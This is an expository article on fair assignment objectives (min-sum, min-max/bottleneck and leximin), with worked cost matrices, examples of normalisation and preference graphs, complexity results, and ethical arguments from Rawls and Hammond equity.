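# Minimising the worst dissatisfaction in an assignment: min-max and leximin objectives

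## Scoring an assignment by its total or by its worst element

An assignment problem is to find the best way to distribute a set of items among a set of agents. The items may be jobs, shifts, school places or papers awaiting review, and the agents may be people or machines. Burkard and Çela, in *Linear Assignment Problems and Extensions*, split every such problem into a structure, which defines what counts as an assignment, and an objective function, which defines what "best" means. In the classical version, the planner minimises the sum of everyone's costs. That sum can be small even when one agent fares very badly, so some planners judge an assignment by its worst element instead.

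### The model

The basic model assigns n items to n agents, one to each. The cost of giving item j to agent i is c(i, j), which might measure a worker's dislike of a shift or a machine's running time on a job. These costs form a cost matrix with a row for each agent and a column for each item. An assignment selects n entries of the matrix, exactly one in each row and each column. There are n! possible assignments, which is 120 for five agents and more than two quintillion for twenty.

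The circled entries, read from the top row to the bottom, form the dissatisfaction vector, which has one cost for each agent. All the objectives below depend only on this vector, so they also apply to problems in which agents receive more than one item. Burkard and Çela mention a rostering problem of this kind, in which each bus driver works many shifts and the planner wants to keep the heaviest load on any driver low. Each driver's entry in the vector is then the total weight of their shifts.

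Golden and Perny (2010), writing on fair optimisation among several agents, use this five-by-five matrix:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Agent 3 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| Agent 4 | 10 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Agent 5 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 3 |

### The smallest total

The min-sum objective minimises the total of the dissatisfaction vector. Here the least total is 14, and two assignments reach it. One gives agents 1 to 5 the items 5, 1, 3, 4 and 2, with dissatisfaction vector (7, 1, 2, 3, 1). The other gives them items 3, 1, 5, 4 and 2, with vector (4, 1, 5, 3, 1).

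A reader can confirm this without going through all 120 cases. Attach the numbers 4, 0, 2, 0, 0 to the five agents and 1, 1, 0, 3, 3 to the five items. In every cell of the matrix, the cost is at least the agent's number plus the item's number. Any assignment uses each agent once and each item once, so its total cannot fall below the sum of all ten numbers, which is 14. To hit 14 exactly, an assignment must stay on cells where the cost equals the two numbers added together. Those cells force agent 2 onto item 1, agent 4 onto item 4 and agent 5 onto item 2. Agents 1 and 3 can then split items 3 and 5 either way round. (The ten numbers are a solution to what Burkard and Çela call the dual of the min-sum problem.)

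So the two assignments tie under min-sum, although the worst-off agent has a cost of 7 in one and 5 in the other. Golden and Perny show only the assignment with the 7, which makes min-sum look somewhat harsher than it has to be, since a planner who noticed the tie could reduce the worst cost from 7 to 5 without raising the total. But min-sum gives the planner no reason to look for ties, and a solver may return either assignment.

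### The smallest worst entry

The min-max objective makes the largest entry of the dissatisfaction vector as small as possible. In this matrix the answer follows almost by elimination. Agent 1's cheapest item is item 3, at a cost of 4, so no assignment can have a worst entry below 4. Suppose then that nobody may bear more than 4:

- Agent 1 must take item 3.
- Agent 3's only remaining item at 4 or less is item 1.
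- Agent 2, with items 1 and 3 gone, must take item 2.
- Agent 5 must take item 5, and item 4 is left for agent 4.

The vector is (4, 3, 3, 3, 3), the only one with a worst entry of 4, and its total is 16. Compared with the less harsh of the two min-sum assignments, agents 2 and 5 each bear 2 more so that agent 3 can bear 2 less. Whether that trade-off is justified is an ethical question.

### Comparing sorted vectors

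Min-max compares two assignments only by the largest entry in each dissatisfaction vector. Leximin, short for "lexicographic maximin", also starts with the largest entries but moves to the next entries when those are equal. It sorts each vector from largest to smallest, and the vector with the smaller entry at the first position where they differ is better. If the sorted vectors are identical, the assignments tie, regardless of which agent has which dissatisfaction.

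| Items for agents 1 to 5 | Dissatisfaction vector | Sorted, worst first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 4, 5 | (4, 3, 3, 3, 3) | (4, 3, 3, 3, 3) | 16 |
| 3, 1, 5, 4, 2 | (4, 1, 5, 3, 1) | (5, 4, 3, 1, 1) | 14 |
| 5, 1, 3, 4, 2 | (7, 1, 2, 3, 1) | (7, 3, 2, 1, 1) | 14 |

The first position is enough to rank these three assignments, because 4 is smaller than 5 and 5 is smaller than 7. *A Greedy and Distributable Approach to the Lexicographic Bottleneck Assignment Problem* (Khoo, Wood and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that requires going further down the list, comparing (5, 3, 3, 3) with (5, 4, 3, 2). Both vectors have a worst entry of 5 and a total of 14, so neither min-max nor min-sum separates them. Under leximin, (5, 3, 3, 3) is better because its second entry is 3 rather than 4.

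When the numbers measure satisfaction instead of dissatisfaction, the procedure starts from the smallest entry instead of the largest. Bouveret and Lemaitre, in *Finding Leximin-Optimal Solutions using Constraint Programming*, compare (4, 10, 3, 5) with (4, 3, 6, 6). Sorted from smallest to largest, these become (3, 4, 5, 10) and (3, 4, 6, 6). The first two entries match, so the third decides the comparison and the 10 is never considered. Because 6 is greater than 5, the second vector wins, even though its total is 19 against 22.

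### Ties and Pareto domination

One assignment Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good for every agent and better for at least one. A planner using min-max may choose a dominated assignment, and so miss a chance to give some agent a better item without making anyone else worse off.

One small change to the matrix is enough. Suppose agent 3 may not take item 1, perhaps for want of a qualification. The assignment with worst entry 4 then drops out, and the lowest worst entry anyone can achieve is 5. Four assignments achieve it:

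| Items for agents 1 to 5 | Dissatisfaction vector | Sorted, worst first | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | (5, 3, 2, 3, 3) | (5, 3, 3, 3, 2) | 16 |
| 3, 1, 5, 4, 2 | (4, 1, 5, 3, 1) | (5, 4, 3, 1, 1) | 14 |
| 1, 3, 5, 4, 2 | (5, 2, 5, 3, 1) | (5, 5, 3, 2, 1) | 16 |
| 3, 2, 5, 4, 1 | (4, 3, 5, 3, 5) | (5, 5, 4, 3, 3) | 20 |

All four are equally good under min-max, yet (4, 1, 5, 3, 1) dominates both (5, 2, 5, 3, 1) and (4, 3, 5, 3, 5). In the last of these, agents 2 and 5 would both be better off if they swapped items. The min-max objective gives no reason to make the swap, because agent 3's cost is 5 either way and the maximum does not change. Bouveret and Lemaitre call this weakness the "drowning effect".

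Leximin cannot go wrong in this way. Suppose assignment B dominates assignment A. If k agents bear at least some cost t under B, the same k agents bear at least t under A, so the k-th largest entry of B is never greater than the k-th largest entry of A. Some agent is strictly better off under B, so B has a lower total and the two sorted vectors cannot be identical. At the first position where they differ, B must have the smaller entry. B therefore beats A under leximin, and A was not a leximin solution. (The lower total also shows that a min-sum solution is never dominated.)

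Khoo and colleagues note that every leximin solution is also a min-max solution, so moving from min-max to leximin never makes the worst entry larger. At least one min-max solution is therefore undominated, and if the min-max solution is unique, as it is in the original matrix, it must be that one. If there are several, a solver that returns the first one it finds may return a dominated solution.

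Leximin avoids dominated assignments, but so does choosing the min-max solution with the smallest total. Burkard and Çela describe a closely related problem, the time-cost assignment problem, in which the planner first minimises the overall duration and then minimises the cost among the assignments that achieve it. In the table above, breaking ties by total selects (4, 1, 5, 3, 1), whereas leximin selects (5, 3, 2, 3, 3) because its second-worst entry is 3 rather than 4.

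The leximin choice is not obviously better. Agents 1, 2 and 5 do worse under it, agent 4 is unaffected, and only agent 3 gains. The worst cost is still 5, but agent 1 now bears it instead of agent 3. Leximin compares sorted costs, so the same position in the sorted vector can belong to different agents in the two assignments. Someone who accepts min-max because the worst-off matter most need not accept everything leximin implies about the second-worst.

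### Limiting the worst case is not the same as equality

Min-max minimises the worst dissatisfaction. It doesn't aim to make everyone's share equal, although the word "egalitarian", which many authors use for it, suggests that it does. *Fairly Wired* (Hartman, Baghel and Segal-Halevi, 2025) studies how to ration electricity when demand exceeds supply, and one of its small examples shows the difference. Three households need 2 kilowatts each, and the supply is 4 kilowatts. Households 1 and 3 have their own lines to the power station, but household 2 gets its power through household 1, so it can be on only when household 1 is on.

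Households 2 and 3 can never be on together, since that would require all three. One of them must therefore be without power at least half the time, so the best attainable minimum share is one half. Running households 1 and 2 for the first half of the day and household 3 alone for the second half achieves this, with shares of (½, ½, ½). Leaving household 1 connected throughout also achieves it, with shares of (1, ½, ½). Max-min, the version of min-max used when the numbers measure satisfaction, treats the two schedules as equally good. Leximin selects the second, because the perfectly equal schedule switches household 1 off for half a day without giving anyone else more power.

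Some objectives do aim at equality itself. Burkard and Çela cite the balanced assignment problem, in which the planner minimises the gap between the largest and smallest costs. In the electricity example, that objective would favour the schedule that wastes power. Ogryczak, Luss and colleagues (2014) make the same distinction in *Fair Optimization and Networks*. Fair optimisation, in their sense, is averse to inequality but does not strictly aim to minimise it.

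### Where the objectives came from

Min-max assignment began in industrial planning, not in ethics. Burkard and Çela credit its first study to Fulkerson, Glicksberg and Gross (1953), in *A Production-Line Assignment Problem*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. *Bottleneck Extrema* (Edmonds and Fulkerson, 1970) describes a matrix whose rows stand for workers and whose columns stand for jobs on a serial production line. Each entry is the rate at which a worker can process items in a job. Every item has to pass through every job, so the slowest worker is the "bottleneck" that limits the output of the whole line and gives the problem its name. The planner therefore wants the smallest rate to be as large as possible. Fulkerson, Glicksberg and Gross solved the problem by relating it to the ordinary min-sum problem, and Gross followed in 1959 with a more efficient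 algorithm.

Burkard and Çela give a second interpretation, with costs in place of rates, in which jobs run on parallel machines and the planner minimises the latest completion time. Plain min-max is enough in both settings, because speeding up the second-slowest worker does not speed up a line that the slowest one is holding back.

That changes when each entry matters in its own right, as it does when the entries belong to people. In operations research, Burkard and Rendl (1991) studied the extended problem of minimising the largest element of a solution, then the second largest, and so on. They covered a broad class of combinatorial problems, including assignment, in which every feasible solution has the same number of elements. By then the idea was two decades old in social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences or welfare into collective decisions. Amartya Sen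 introduced the leximin rule in 1970, and John Rawls stated a version of it the following year in *A Theory of Justice*, as a principle for judging the basic structure of a society.

### One objective, several names

Because the two traditions grew up separately, a search under one name will miss much of the work published under the other.

| Name used here | In operations research | In fair division and social choice |
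|---|---|---|
| Min-sum | Linear sum assignment | Utilitarian |
| Min-max | Bottleneck assignment | Egalitarian, max-min |
| Leximin | Lexicographic bottleneck, lexicographic minimax, leximax | Leximin |

In work on communication networks, "max-min fairness" usually means the full lexicographic version, not just maximising the smallest share. Ogryczak and colleagues use the term this way.

The other possible mistake is to sort in the wrong direction. Leximin was originally defined for things people want, and it makes the smallest entries as large as possible. Some authors apply it to things people do not want without reversing it. *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (2026), which deals with dividing a sum too small to meet everybody's claim, describes one standard rule as maximising the leximin order over awards and another as maximising it over losses. This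 is harmless in a claims problem because the total loss is fixed, so raising the smallest losses leads to the same division as lowering the largest. In an assignment the total can vary, and a routine that maximised the smallest cost would make everybody worse off. A planner who has a matrix of costs and a leximin program written for utilities should reverse the sign of every entry before running it.

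## Choosing what counts as dissatisfaction, and whose

Min-max and leximin start from a vector of dissatisfaction values, which the planner has to construct. The planner first chooses whose dissatisfaction to measure, and then the scale to measure it on. These choices matter more for min-max than for min-sum, because a single entry decides the min-max result.

### Whose treatment the entries record

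In a one-to-one assignment, each selected cell of the cost matrix belongs to one agent and one item, so listing the costs by agent, by item or by agent–item pair gives the same numbers. The lists differ once an agent can receive several items.

If two drivers must cover four shifts with weights 6, 2, 2 and 2, and the entries are the drivers' totals, min-max gives one driver the heavy shift and the other the three light ones, for a vector of (6, 6). If the entries are single driver–shift pairs, the worst entry is 6 under every rota, so a rota in which one driver works all four shifts ties for best. Pairs make sense when the harm comes from one bad match and does not accumulate, as when a driver gets a route they were never trained for. Totals make sense for workloads, and for machines, whose total load determines when they finish. A conference organiser may prefer one entry per paper, because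 a paper can have ill-matched reviewers even when the reviewers are content.

*Robust and fair work allocation* (Allouah, Kroer and colleagues, 2022) studies a planning problem at Meta, in which the hours of human content reviewers are divided among categories of harmful content. Each category must receive enough hours for its forecast workload, and its entry in the vector is the number of hours it receives beyond that. These spare hours protect the category against a surge that the forecast missed. The reviewers have no entries, so the vector does not record how much violent material each of them has to look at. A planner who cares about that needs a constraint or a second vector.

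### Four scales for one matrix

The five-by-five matrix of the previous section shows how much depends on the scale. Its raw costs can be replaced by three other measures:

- Rank is the item's place in the agent's own order, with 1 for the cheapest. Items with equal costs share a rank.
- Shortfall is the cost minus the agent's lowest possible cost.
- Ratio is the cost divided by the agent's lowest possible cost.

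The lowest costs for agents 1 to 5 are 4, 1, 2, 1 and 1. Leximin then gives these results:

| Scale | Worst entry on that scale | Items for agents 1 to 5 | Raw costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cost | 4 | 3, 2, 1, 4, 5 | (4, 3, 3, 3, 3) |
| Shortfall | 2 | 3, 2, 1, 4, 5 | (4, 3, 3, 3, 3) |
| | | or 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | (5, 3, 2, 3, 3) |
| Rank | 3 | 3, 1, 5, 4, 2 | (4, 1, 5, 3, 1) |
| | | or 5, 1, 3, 4, 2 | (7, 1, 2, 3, 1) |
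| Ratio | 3 | 5, 1, 3, 4, 2 | (7, 1, 2, 3, 1) |

On ratios, leximin selects the harsher of the two min-sum assignments, the one that leaves agent 1 with a cost of 7. That 7 is only 1.75 times agent 1's best cost. Agent 4 bears a cost of 3, which is three times its best, so on this scale agent 4 is the worst off. (No assignment can do better than 3, because agents 4 and 5 would both need item 2.)

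Raw costs are the natural choice when their unit means the same for everyone, as with machine hours and sometimes money. *On the fair division of a random object* (2019) usually divides each agent's utility by its average, but it drops this step when agents measure utility in money and can transfer it, since cash compensation then achieves fairness.

Ranks are much easier to collect than costs, but they don't show how strongly people feel. For example, agent 1's third choice has a cost of 7, while agent 2's has a cost of only 3.

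A shortfall counts only the dissatisfaction that some assignment could have prevented. Agent 1's dissatisfaction is at least 4 under every assignment, so the planner is responsible only for the excess over 4. The drawback is that an agent who fares badly with every item can have a shortfall of zero and look perfectly satisfied.

The ratio has the advantage of not depending on the unit. *Fair solutions for some multiagent optimization problems* divides the utility each agent gets by the most that agent could have got, then maximises the lowest ratio. The ratio is more awkward for costs, because it is undefined if an agent's best cost is zero, and if the best cost is close to zero, even a trivial cost produces an enormous ratio.

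Meta's planners had to choose between differences and ratios. When their rule used differences, all categories but one received about 60 hours more than their forecast. When it used ratios, all but the same one received about 128% of their forecast. Allouah and colleagues prove that the extra hours, or the ratios, are exactly equal across categories when every reviewing firm can handle every category. Ratios seem right if forecasting errors grow with volume. But a newly created category may have a forecast of zero because there is no history to learn from, and 128% of that forecast would give it no hours.

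They also tried leximin after raising each category's spare hours to the power of its forecast. The smallest category then received a large part of the surplus, because a number raised to a small power has to be very large to match the others. They judged the result a poor fit for the business, although it was leximin-optimal on the scale they had chosen.

### Comparing levels and comparing differences

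Min-max requires comparing people's levels of welfare to identify who is worst off. Min-sum requires comparing differences in welfare to weigh one person's loss against another's gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* calls these level comparisons and unit comparisons, and neither kind implies the other.

Two changes to the matrix show this. The first adds 4 to every cost of agent 2, as if agent 2 had started from a worse position. Every assignment's total rises by 4, so the min-sum solutions stay the same. The min-max solution changes because agent 2 now bears at least 5, and the only assignment with a worst entry of 5 gives the agents items 3, 1, 5, 4 and 2. A planner using min-max, unlike one using min-sum, must therefore know whether agent 2 really does start from a worse position.

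Cubing every cost in the original matrix leaves the min-max and leximin solutions unchanged, because a larger cost is still larger after cubing. This time the min-sum solution changes. The assignment with costs (4, 3, 3, 3, 3) has a cubed total of 172, the lowest of all 120 assignments, while the two former winners have 218 and 380. A planner who can rank everyone's situations against each other, but cannot say how far apart they are, can use leximin but has no basis for min-sum.

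If welfare cannot be compared between people at all, the planner cannot use either objective. Arrow's impossibility theorem then applies, which shows that no rule for ranking three or more outcomes can satisfy a short list of modest conditions, one of which is that no single person dictates the ranking.

Shortfalls and ratios still require comparisons between people, even though the planner computes each one from a single agent's numbers. Treating two equal shortfalls as equally bad is such a comparison, and a contestable one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who is content with cheap food and another who finds only caviar satisfactory. A scale that sets everyone's best outcome equal treats the two as equally well off when each has their favourite, which is not obviously fair. Measuring resources instead of welfare avoids some of this difficulty. Rawls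 applied leximin to "primary goods", such as income and rights, rather than to how satisfied people feel.

### Ten identical items

Suppose two agents share ten identical items. Agent 1 values each item at 1, and agent 2 values each at 4. Leximin gives agent 1 eight items and agent 2 two, so each receives a total value of 8. Moving one item to agent 2 would reduce agent 1's total to 7, while moving one to agent 1 would reduce agent 2's total to 4.

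Agent 2 values agent 1's bundle at 32, four times as much as its own. This is one case of a construction in *When Maximum Nash Welfare Becomes Strongly Fair* (Lin, Wu and Zhou, 2025), in which agent 2 values every item k times as highly as agent 1 does and receives one item for every k that agent 1 receives. *On the Fairness of Normalized p-Means for Allocating Goods and Chores* (Eckart, Psomas and Verma, 2024) uses values of 1 for agent 1 and 1 billion for agent 2. Max-min then gives agent 2 only one item, while maximising the total gives agent 2 all ten.

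Whether an eight-two split is unfair depends on what the 4 means. If the items are hours of heating and agent 2's flat warms up four times as fast, the split leaves both flats equally warm, as an egalitarian planner would want. But if agent 1 marked the items out of 10 and agent 2 marked them out of 40, agent 2 gets three fewer items than in an equal split only because the agents used different scales.

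Normalising removes such differences. The planner divides each agent's values by the value that agent places on all the items together, here 10 and 40. Every item is then worth 0.1 to both agents, and leximin gives them five each. Maximising the total of the normalised values would not favour any split, since every split adds up to 1. But if the flats really do warm up at different rates, normalising removes a difference that should affect the assignment.

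If the items are chores instead of goods, the same numbers favour agent 2. Suppose agent 1 rates the burden of each of ten chores at 1 and agent 2 rates it at 4. Min-max again assigns eight to agent 1 and two to agent 2. An agent who uses a larger scale gets fewer goods but also fewer chores, so agents who expect chores have a reason to exaggerate.

### What normalising guarantees and what it costs

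An allocation of goods is proportional if each of the n agents receives at least 1/n of the value they place on all the goods. When the goods are divisible, max-min on normalised values always achieves this, because splitting every item equally would give everyone exactly 1/n, so the largest attainable minimum is at least 1/n. By the same argument, min-max on normalised costs never gives anyone more than 1/n of their total cost when chores are divisible.

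Eckart and colleagues show how the guarantee for chores weakens as the objective moves from the worst case towards the total. They minimise the p-mean of the normalised costs, which is the p-th root of the average of the costs raised to the power p. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as p grows it approaches the maximum. With n agents, nobody bears more than n^(1/p) times a proportional share. For ten agents the factor is about 1.26 at p = 10 and about 3.2 at p = 2. At p = 1 it is 10, which guarantees nothing, because ten proportional shares make up all the chores. They also prove that no objective computed only from raw costs can improve on a factor of n.

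When goods are indivisible and there are three or more agents, maximising a normalised p-mean with p below zero can give an agent a bundle that would still fall short of a proportional share with one more item added.

Normalising also has a drawback, which Segal-Halevi and Sziklai (2015) analyse for a divisible resource in *Monotonicity and Competitive Equilibrium in Cake-cutting*. In one example, Alice and Bob each value the left slice of a cake at 12 and the right slice at 0, while Carl values the left slice at 21 and the right at 9.

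| Rule | Alice | Bob | Carl | Carl's share of his total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin on raw values | 6 | 6 | 9 | 3/10 |
| Leximin on normalised values | 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 5/12 |

With raw values, Carl gets less than a third of the cake by his own estimate, so the division is not proportional. With normalised values, all three get 5/12 by their own estimates.

But leximin on normalised values can make people worse off when there is more to share. In another of their examples, Alice and Bob each hold 9 out of a total of 18, and three other people each hold 10 out of 18. A new slice is then added that is worth 18 to each of the other three and nothing to Alice or Bob. If the three split it equally, each holds 16, but their totals have doubled to 36, so their normalised shares fall below one half. Leximin on normalised values then raises their shares by moving cake from Alice and Bob, who drop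 from 9 to about 8.1. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai prove that no one loses under leximin on raw values when the cake grows, so a planner who expects the supply to change has to weigh that against proportionality.

### Counting the items an agent misses

All of this assumes that agents can supply numbers. Many people cannot put a value on each of thirty items, or even rank them all, but can say which they prefer in some of the pairs. *Allocation of Indivisible Items with Individual Preference Graphs* (Chiarelli, Dallard and colleagues, 2022) introduced a measure of dissatisfaction for this situation, using the example of parents dividing presents among their children.

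Each child's preferences form a graph. Its points are the presents the child would like, and an arrow from one present to another means that the child prefers the first. A chain of arrows means the same for the presents at its two ends, and no chain may lead back to its start. Two presents with no chain between them are not compared. The child's dissatisfaction is the number of presents in the graph for which the child receives neither that present nor one they prefer to it. The other presents in the graph count towards satisfaction.

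Suppose a child prefers a bicycle to a scooter and a scooter to a ball, and separately prefers a telescope to a book:

| Presents received | Presents causing dissatisfaction | Dissatisfaction | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All five | 5 | 0 |
| Scooter | Bicycle, telescope, book | 3 | 2 |
| Scooter and ball | Bicycle, telescope, book | 3 | 2 |
| Bicycle | Telescope, book | 2 | 3 |
| Bicycle and book | Telescope | 1 | 4 |

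Adding the ball to the scooter doesn't change the child's dissatisfaction, because the child already has something better than a ball. This suits items that make lesser ones redundant, such as a qualification that includes a lower one, but not food parcels, where a second parcel is worth having even if it is worse than the first. The measure also counts every missed item as one unit, whether it is a bicycle or a book. Min-max then treats one missed item as equally bad for every child, so the planner is still comparing levels of dissatisfaction between people.

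If a child ranks all the presents in a single line, the dissatisfaction measure reduces to the rank of the best present the child receives, minus 1.

### When everyone shares one graph

In *Minimizing Maximum Dissatisfaction in the Allocation of Indivisible Items*, Chiarelli, Dallard and colleagues (2023) study the case in which all agents have the same graph, perhaps because the agents discussed the items and agreed. Their algorithm for two agents solves the min-max problem in linear time, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of items and arrows.

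Call an item a top item if nobody prefers anything to it. In the example these are the bicycle and the telescope. The method has three steps:

1. Divide the top items between the two agents as equally as possible. Child 1 gets the bicycle and child 2 the telescope.
2. Remove the top items and find the new top items, which are the scooter and the book.
3. Give each agent the new top items that their own first items do not already better. Child 1 gets the book and child 2 the scooter.

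The two agents never need the same item in step 3. Each new top item lies below some original top item, and the agent who holds that original item does not need the new one. Every item further down lies below a new top item, so neither agent misses it. Child 1 therefore misses only the telescope and child 2 only the bicycle, so each has a dissatisfaction of 1.

No allocation can do better. Only one agent can have each top item, and that item counts towards the other agent's dissatisfaction because no item is better. The two dissatisfactions therefore add up to at least the number of top items, so the larger is at least half that number, rounded up.

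This argument fails with three agents, because giving a top item to one agent leaves two without it, and an item further down can go to only one of those who need it. Chiarelli and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete for any fixed number of agents that is three or more, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

Their proof turns a map-colouring type of problem into an allocation. The task is to colour the points of a network with k colours so that no two linked points match. Each point becomes a top item, each link becomes an item below the two points it joins, and each colour becomes an agent. If one agent holds both ends of a link, that agent betters the link's item twice over, and the duplication is wasted. The lowest conceivable dissatisfaction is attainable only if there is no such waste, which means that linked points go to different agents, as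 in a valid colouring. (The proof uses k copies of the network and rotates the agents through them, so that everyone ends up with the same dissatisfaction.)

Minimising total dissatisfaction is also hard. *Allocation of Indivisible Items with a Common Preference Graph* (2024) gives a polynomial algorithm for two agents and shows NP-hardness for three, the same boundary as for the min-max objective. Restricting the preferences helps more than changing the objective. If the shared graph consists of separate groups, each with one favourite and several lesser items that agents do not compare with each other, the min-max problem is solvable in polynomial time for any number of agents.

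### When each agent has their own graph

The problem is harder when each agent has their own preference graph. Chiarelli and colleagues show that min-max is then NP-complete even for two agents. It becomes easy again if each agent ranks all the items they want in a single order. If each agent's preferences consist only of separate pairs, with one item preferred in each, min-sum takes polynomial time but min-max is NP-complete when the number of agents is unlimited.

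Individual graphs also require a choice between minimising the largest dissatisfaction and maximising the smallest satisfaction. An agent's satisfaction and dissatisfaction always add up to the number of items in that agent's graph. If all agents share a graph of n items, each agent's dissatisfaction is n minus their satisfaction, so the most dissatisfied agent is also the least satisfied and the two objectives are equivalent. With individual graphs, the number of items can vary between agents, and the two objectives can then lead to different assignments.

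Chiarelli and colleagues give an example with three items, a, b and c. Agent 1 wants all three and has no preferences among them, agent 2 wants only b, and agent 3 wants only c.

| Allocation to agents 1, 2 and 3 | Dissatisfaction | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| a; b; c | (2, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| a and b; nothing; c | (1, 1, 0) | (2, 0, 1) |

Maximising the smallest satisfaction selects the first allocation, in which everyone gets something. Minimising the largest dissatisfaction selects the second, in which agent 2 gets nothing, because agent 1 misses two items in the first. Agent 1 gets priority only because its list is longer. Total dissatisfaction is the fixed total length of the lists minus total satisfaction, so min-sum ranks allocations the same way on either measure, and these two tie.

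A planner who wants to keep the dissatisfaction measure can divide each agent's count by the length of their list. The vectors become (2/3, 0, 0) and (1/3, 1, 0), and min-max now selects the first, which gives everyone something.

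## Deciding whether the worst case should govern

A planner can have a technical or an ethical reason for judging an assignment by its worst element. The technical reason is that when tasks run in parallel, the whole job ends only when the slowest task does. The ethical reason is that a person with a bad assignment may have a stronger claim on the planner than people who are already doing well. Only the ethical reason needs a moral argument, and it needs a good one, because absolute priority for the worst-off can impose heavy losses on everyone else for a small gain.

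### Tasks that run in parallel

Suppose five machines start at the same time with one job each, and a customer is waiting to collect all five jobs together. The customer waits 9 hours if the running times are 9, 8, 8, 8 and 8 hours, and 10 hours if they are 10, 1, 1, 1 and 1. If only the wait matters, the first assignment is better, even though it takes 41 machine-hours and the second takes 14. The planner is minimising the makespan, the time at which the last machine finishes, and the reason for doing so doesn't depend on fairness to the machines.

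This changes once machine time has a price. The first assignment saves one hour of waiting and uses 27 extra machine-hours, so it is worthwhile only if an hour of the customer's time is worth more than 27 machine-hours.

### Rawls's difference principle

The ethical case usually starts from the American philosopher John Rawls, whose difference principle permits inequalities in income and wealth only when they benefit the least advantaged members of society as much as possible. Its lexical version is leximin applied to social groups. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) derived his principles from an imagined agreement among free and rational people in an "original position" of equality, where nobody knows which place in society they will occupy. He argued mainly against utilitarianism, denying that a larger sum of advantages for the many can justify sacrifices imposed on a few.

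Rawls meant these principles for a society's main institutions, so they concern people's prospects over a whole life. A shift rota matters much less, and the worker with the worst shift in March may have the best one in April. Gibson's *Rawlsian Contractualism and Healthcare Allocation* makes a similar point about medicine, describing leximin as only loosely inspired by Rawls and its relation to his considered view as unclear. A planner who cites Rawls to support a min-max rota is therefore arguing by analogy, and the analogy is better for assignments that shape a life, such as school places, than for those that last a week.

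### Hammond's equity condition

Another route to leximin does not depend on Rawls's social contract. It lays down conditions for comparing any two dissatisfaction vectors and proves that only leximin meets them all. The economist Peter Hammond published the theorem in 1976, and d’Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, restated it in terms of utility levels. In terms of costs, the conditions are:

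- Anonymity: two assignments tie if they have the same costs attached to different people.
- Strong Pareto: an assignment is better than any other that it Pareto-dominates.
- Hammond equity: suppose that only two people's costs differ between two assignments, and that the same one of them is worse off under both. The assignment which that person prefers is then better.

D'Aspremont and Gevers also require the ranking of two assignments to depend only on people's dissatisfaction under those two. Their equity condition is slightly stronger than Hammond's.

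To prove this, we sort two vectors from worst to best, which anonymity allows, and call the one that wins under leximin A and the other B. At the first position where they differ, the deciding position, A has the smaller cost, but it may have larger costs further down. Starting from B, we slightly reduce the cost at the deciding position, keeping it above A's cost there, and raise one of the later costs that is larger in A to its level in A. Hammond equity counts this as an improvement because the person at the deciding position bears more than the other person both before and after. We repeat this for every later position where A is worse, then lower any remaining costs to their levels in A, which is an improvement by strong Pareto. Every step from B to A is an improvement, so A is better.

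Anonymity and strong Pareto are hard to dispute, but min-sum satisfies both, so the case for leximin depends mainly on Hammond equity, which is a demanding condition. Ogryczak (2005), in *Multicriteria Models for Fair Resource Allocation*, uses a milder one, the Pigou–Dalton principle of transfers, under which moving a small amount from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement. In a Pigou–Dalton transfer the worse-off person gains exactly what the other loses, whereas Hammond equity counts the transfer as an improvement however much more the better-off person loses than the worse-off person gains.

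In an example from Ogryczak, each pair lists two people's satisfactions. The principle of transfers ranks (0.02, 0.99) above (0.01, 1), because 0.01 has moved from the better-off person to the worse-off one. The principle does not rank (0.01, 1) against (0.02, 0.02). Leximin ranks (0.02, 0.02) higher, although one person gains 0.01 and the other loses 0.98.

D’Aspremont and Gevers also derive leximin without Hammond equity. They assume instead that the planner can compare people's levels of welfare but not their gains and losses, and that people who are indifferent between the options have no influence on the ranking. Together with the other conditions, these assumptions leave only leximin and its mirror image, which gives absolute priority to the best-off and has to be ruled out separately.

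If the planner can instead compare gains and losses but not levels, then anonymity, strong Pareto and independence of third options lead to min-sum. So the two objectives follow from nearly the same conditions, and the difference is which kind of comparison the planner can make between people. Many planners can make both kinds, at least roughly, and then neither theorem determines which objective to use. D'Aspremont and Gevers themselves think it illusory to prefer leximin on the basis that it needs less information.

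### An agent who dislikes everything

A common complaint about min-max is that one agent who is hard to please ruins the result for all the others. Golden and Perny's second matrix seems to confirm it:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Agent 3 | 4 | 9 | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| Agent 4 | 10 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
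| Agent 5 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 4 |

Golden and Perny compare a min-max solution with cost vector (9, 4, 4, 2, 4) and total 23 to the min-sum solution (10, 1, 2, 2, 1), whose total is 16. Agent 1 has a cost of 9 or 10 in any assignment. The min-max solution lowers agent 1's cost by 1 but raises the other agents' costs by a total of 8.

But their min-max solution is a poor one. Once agent 1 has a cost of 9, nobody else's cost matters to min-max unless it exceeds 9. Half of the 120 possible assignments therefore tie for best, with totals from 17 to 36. Leximin chooses among them more carefully:

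| Solution | Items for agents 1 to 5 | Dissatisfaction vector | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max, as Golden and Perny give it | 3, 2, 1, 4, 5 | (9, 4, 4, 2, 4) | 23 |
| Leximin | 4, 1, 3, 2, 5 | (9, 1, 2, 1, 4) | 17 |
| Leximin, tied | 4, 1, 3, 5, 2 | (9, 1, 2, 4, 1) | 17 |
| Min-sum | 5, 1, 3, 4, 2 | (10, 1, 2, 2, 1) | 16 |

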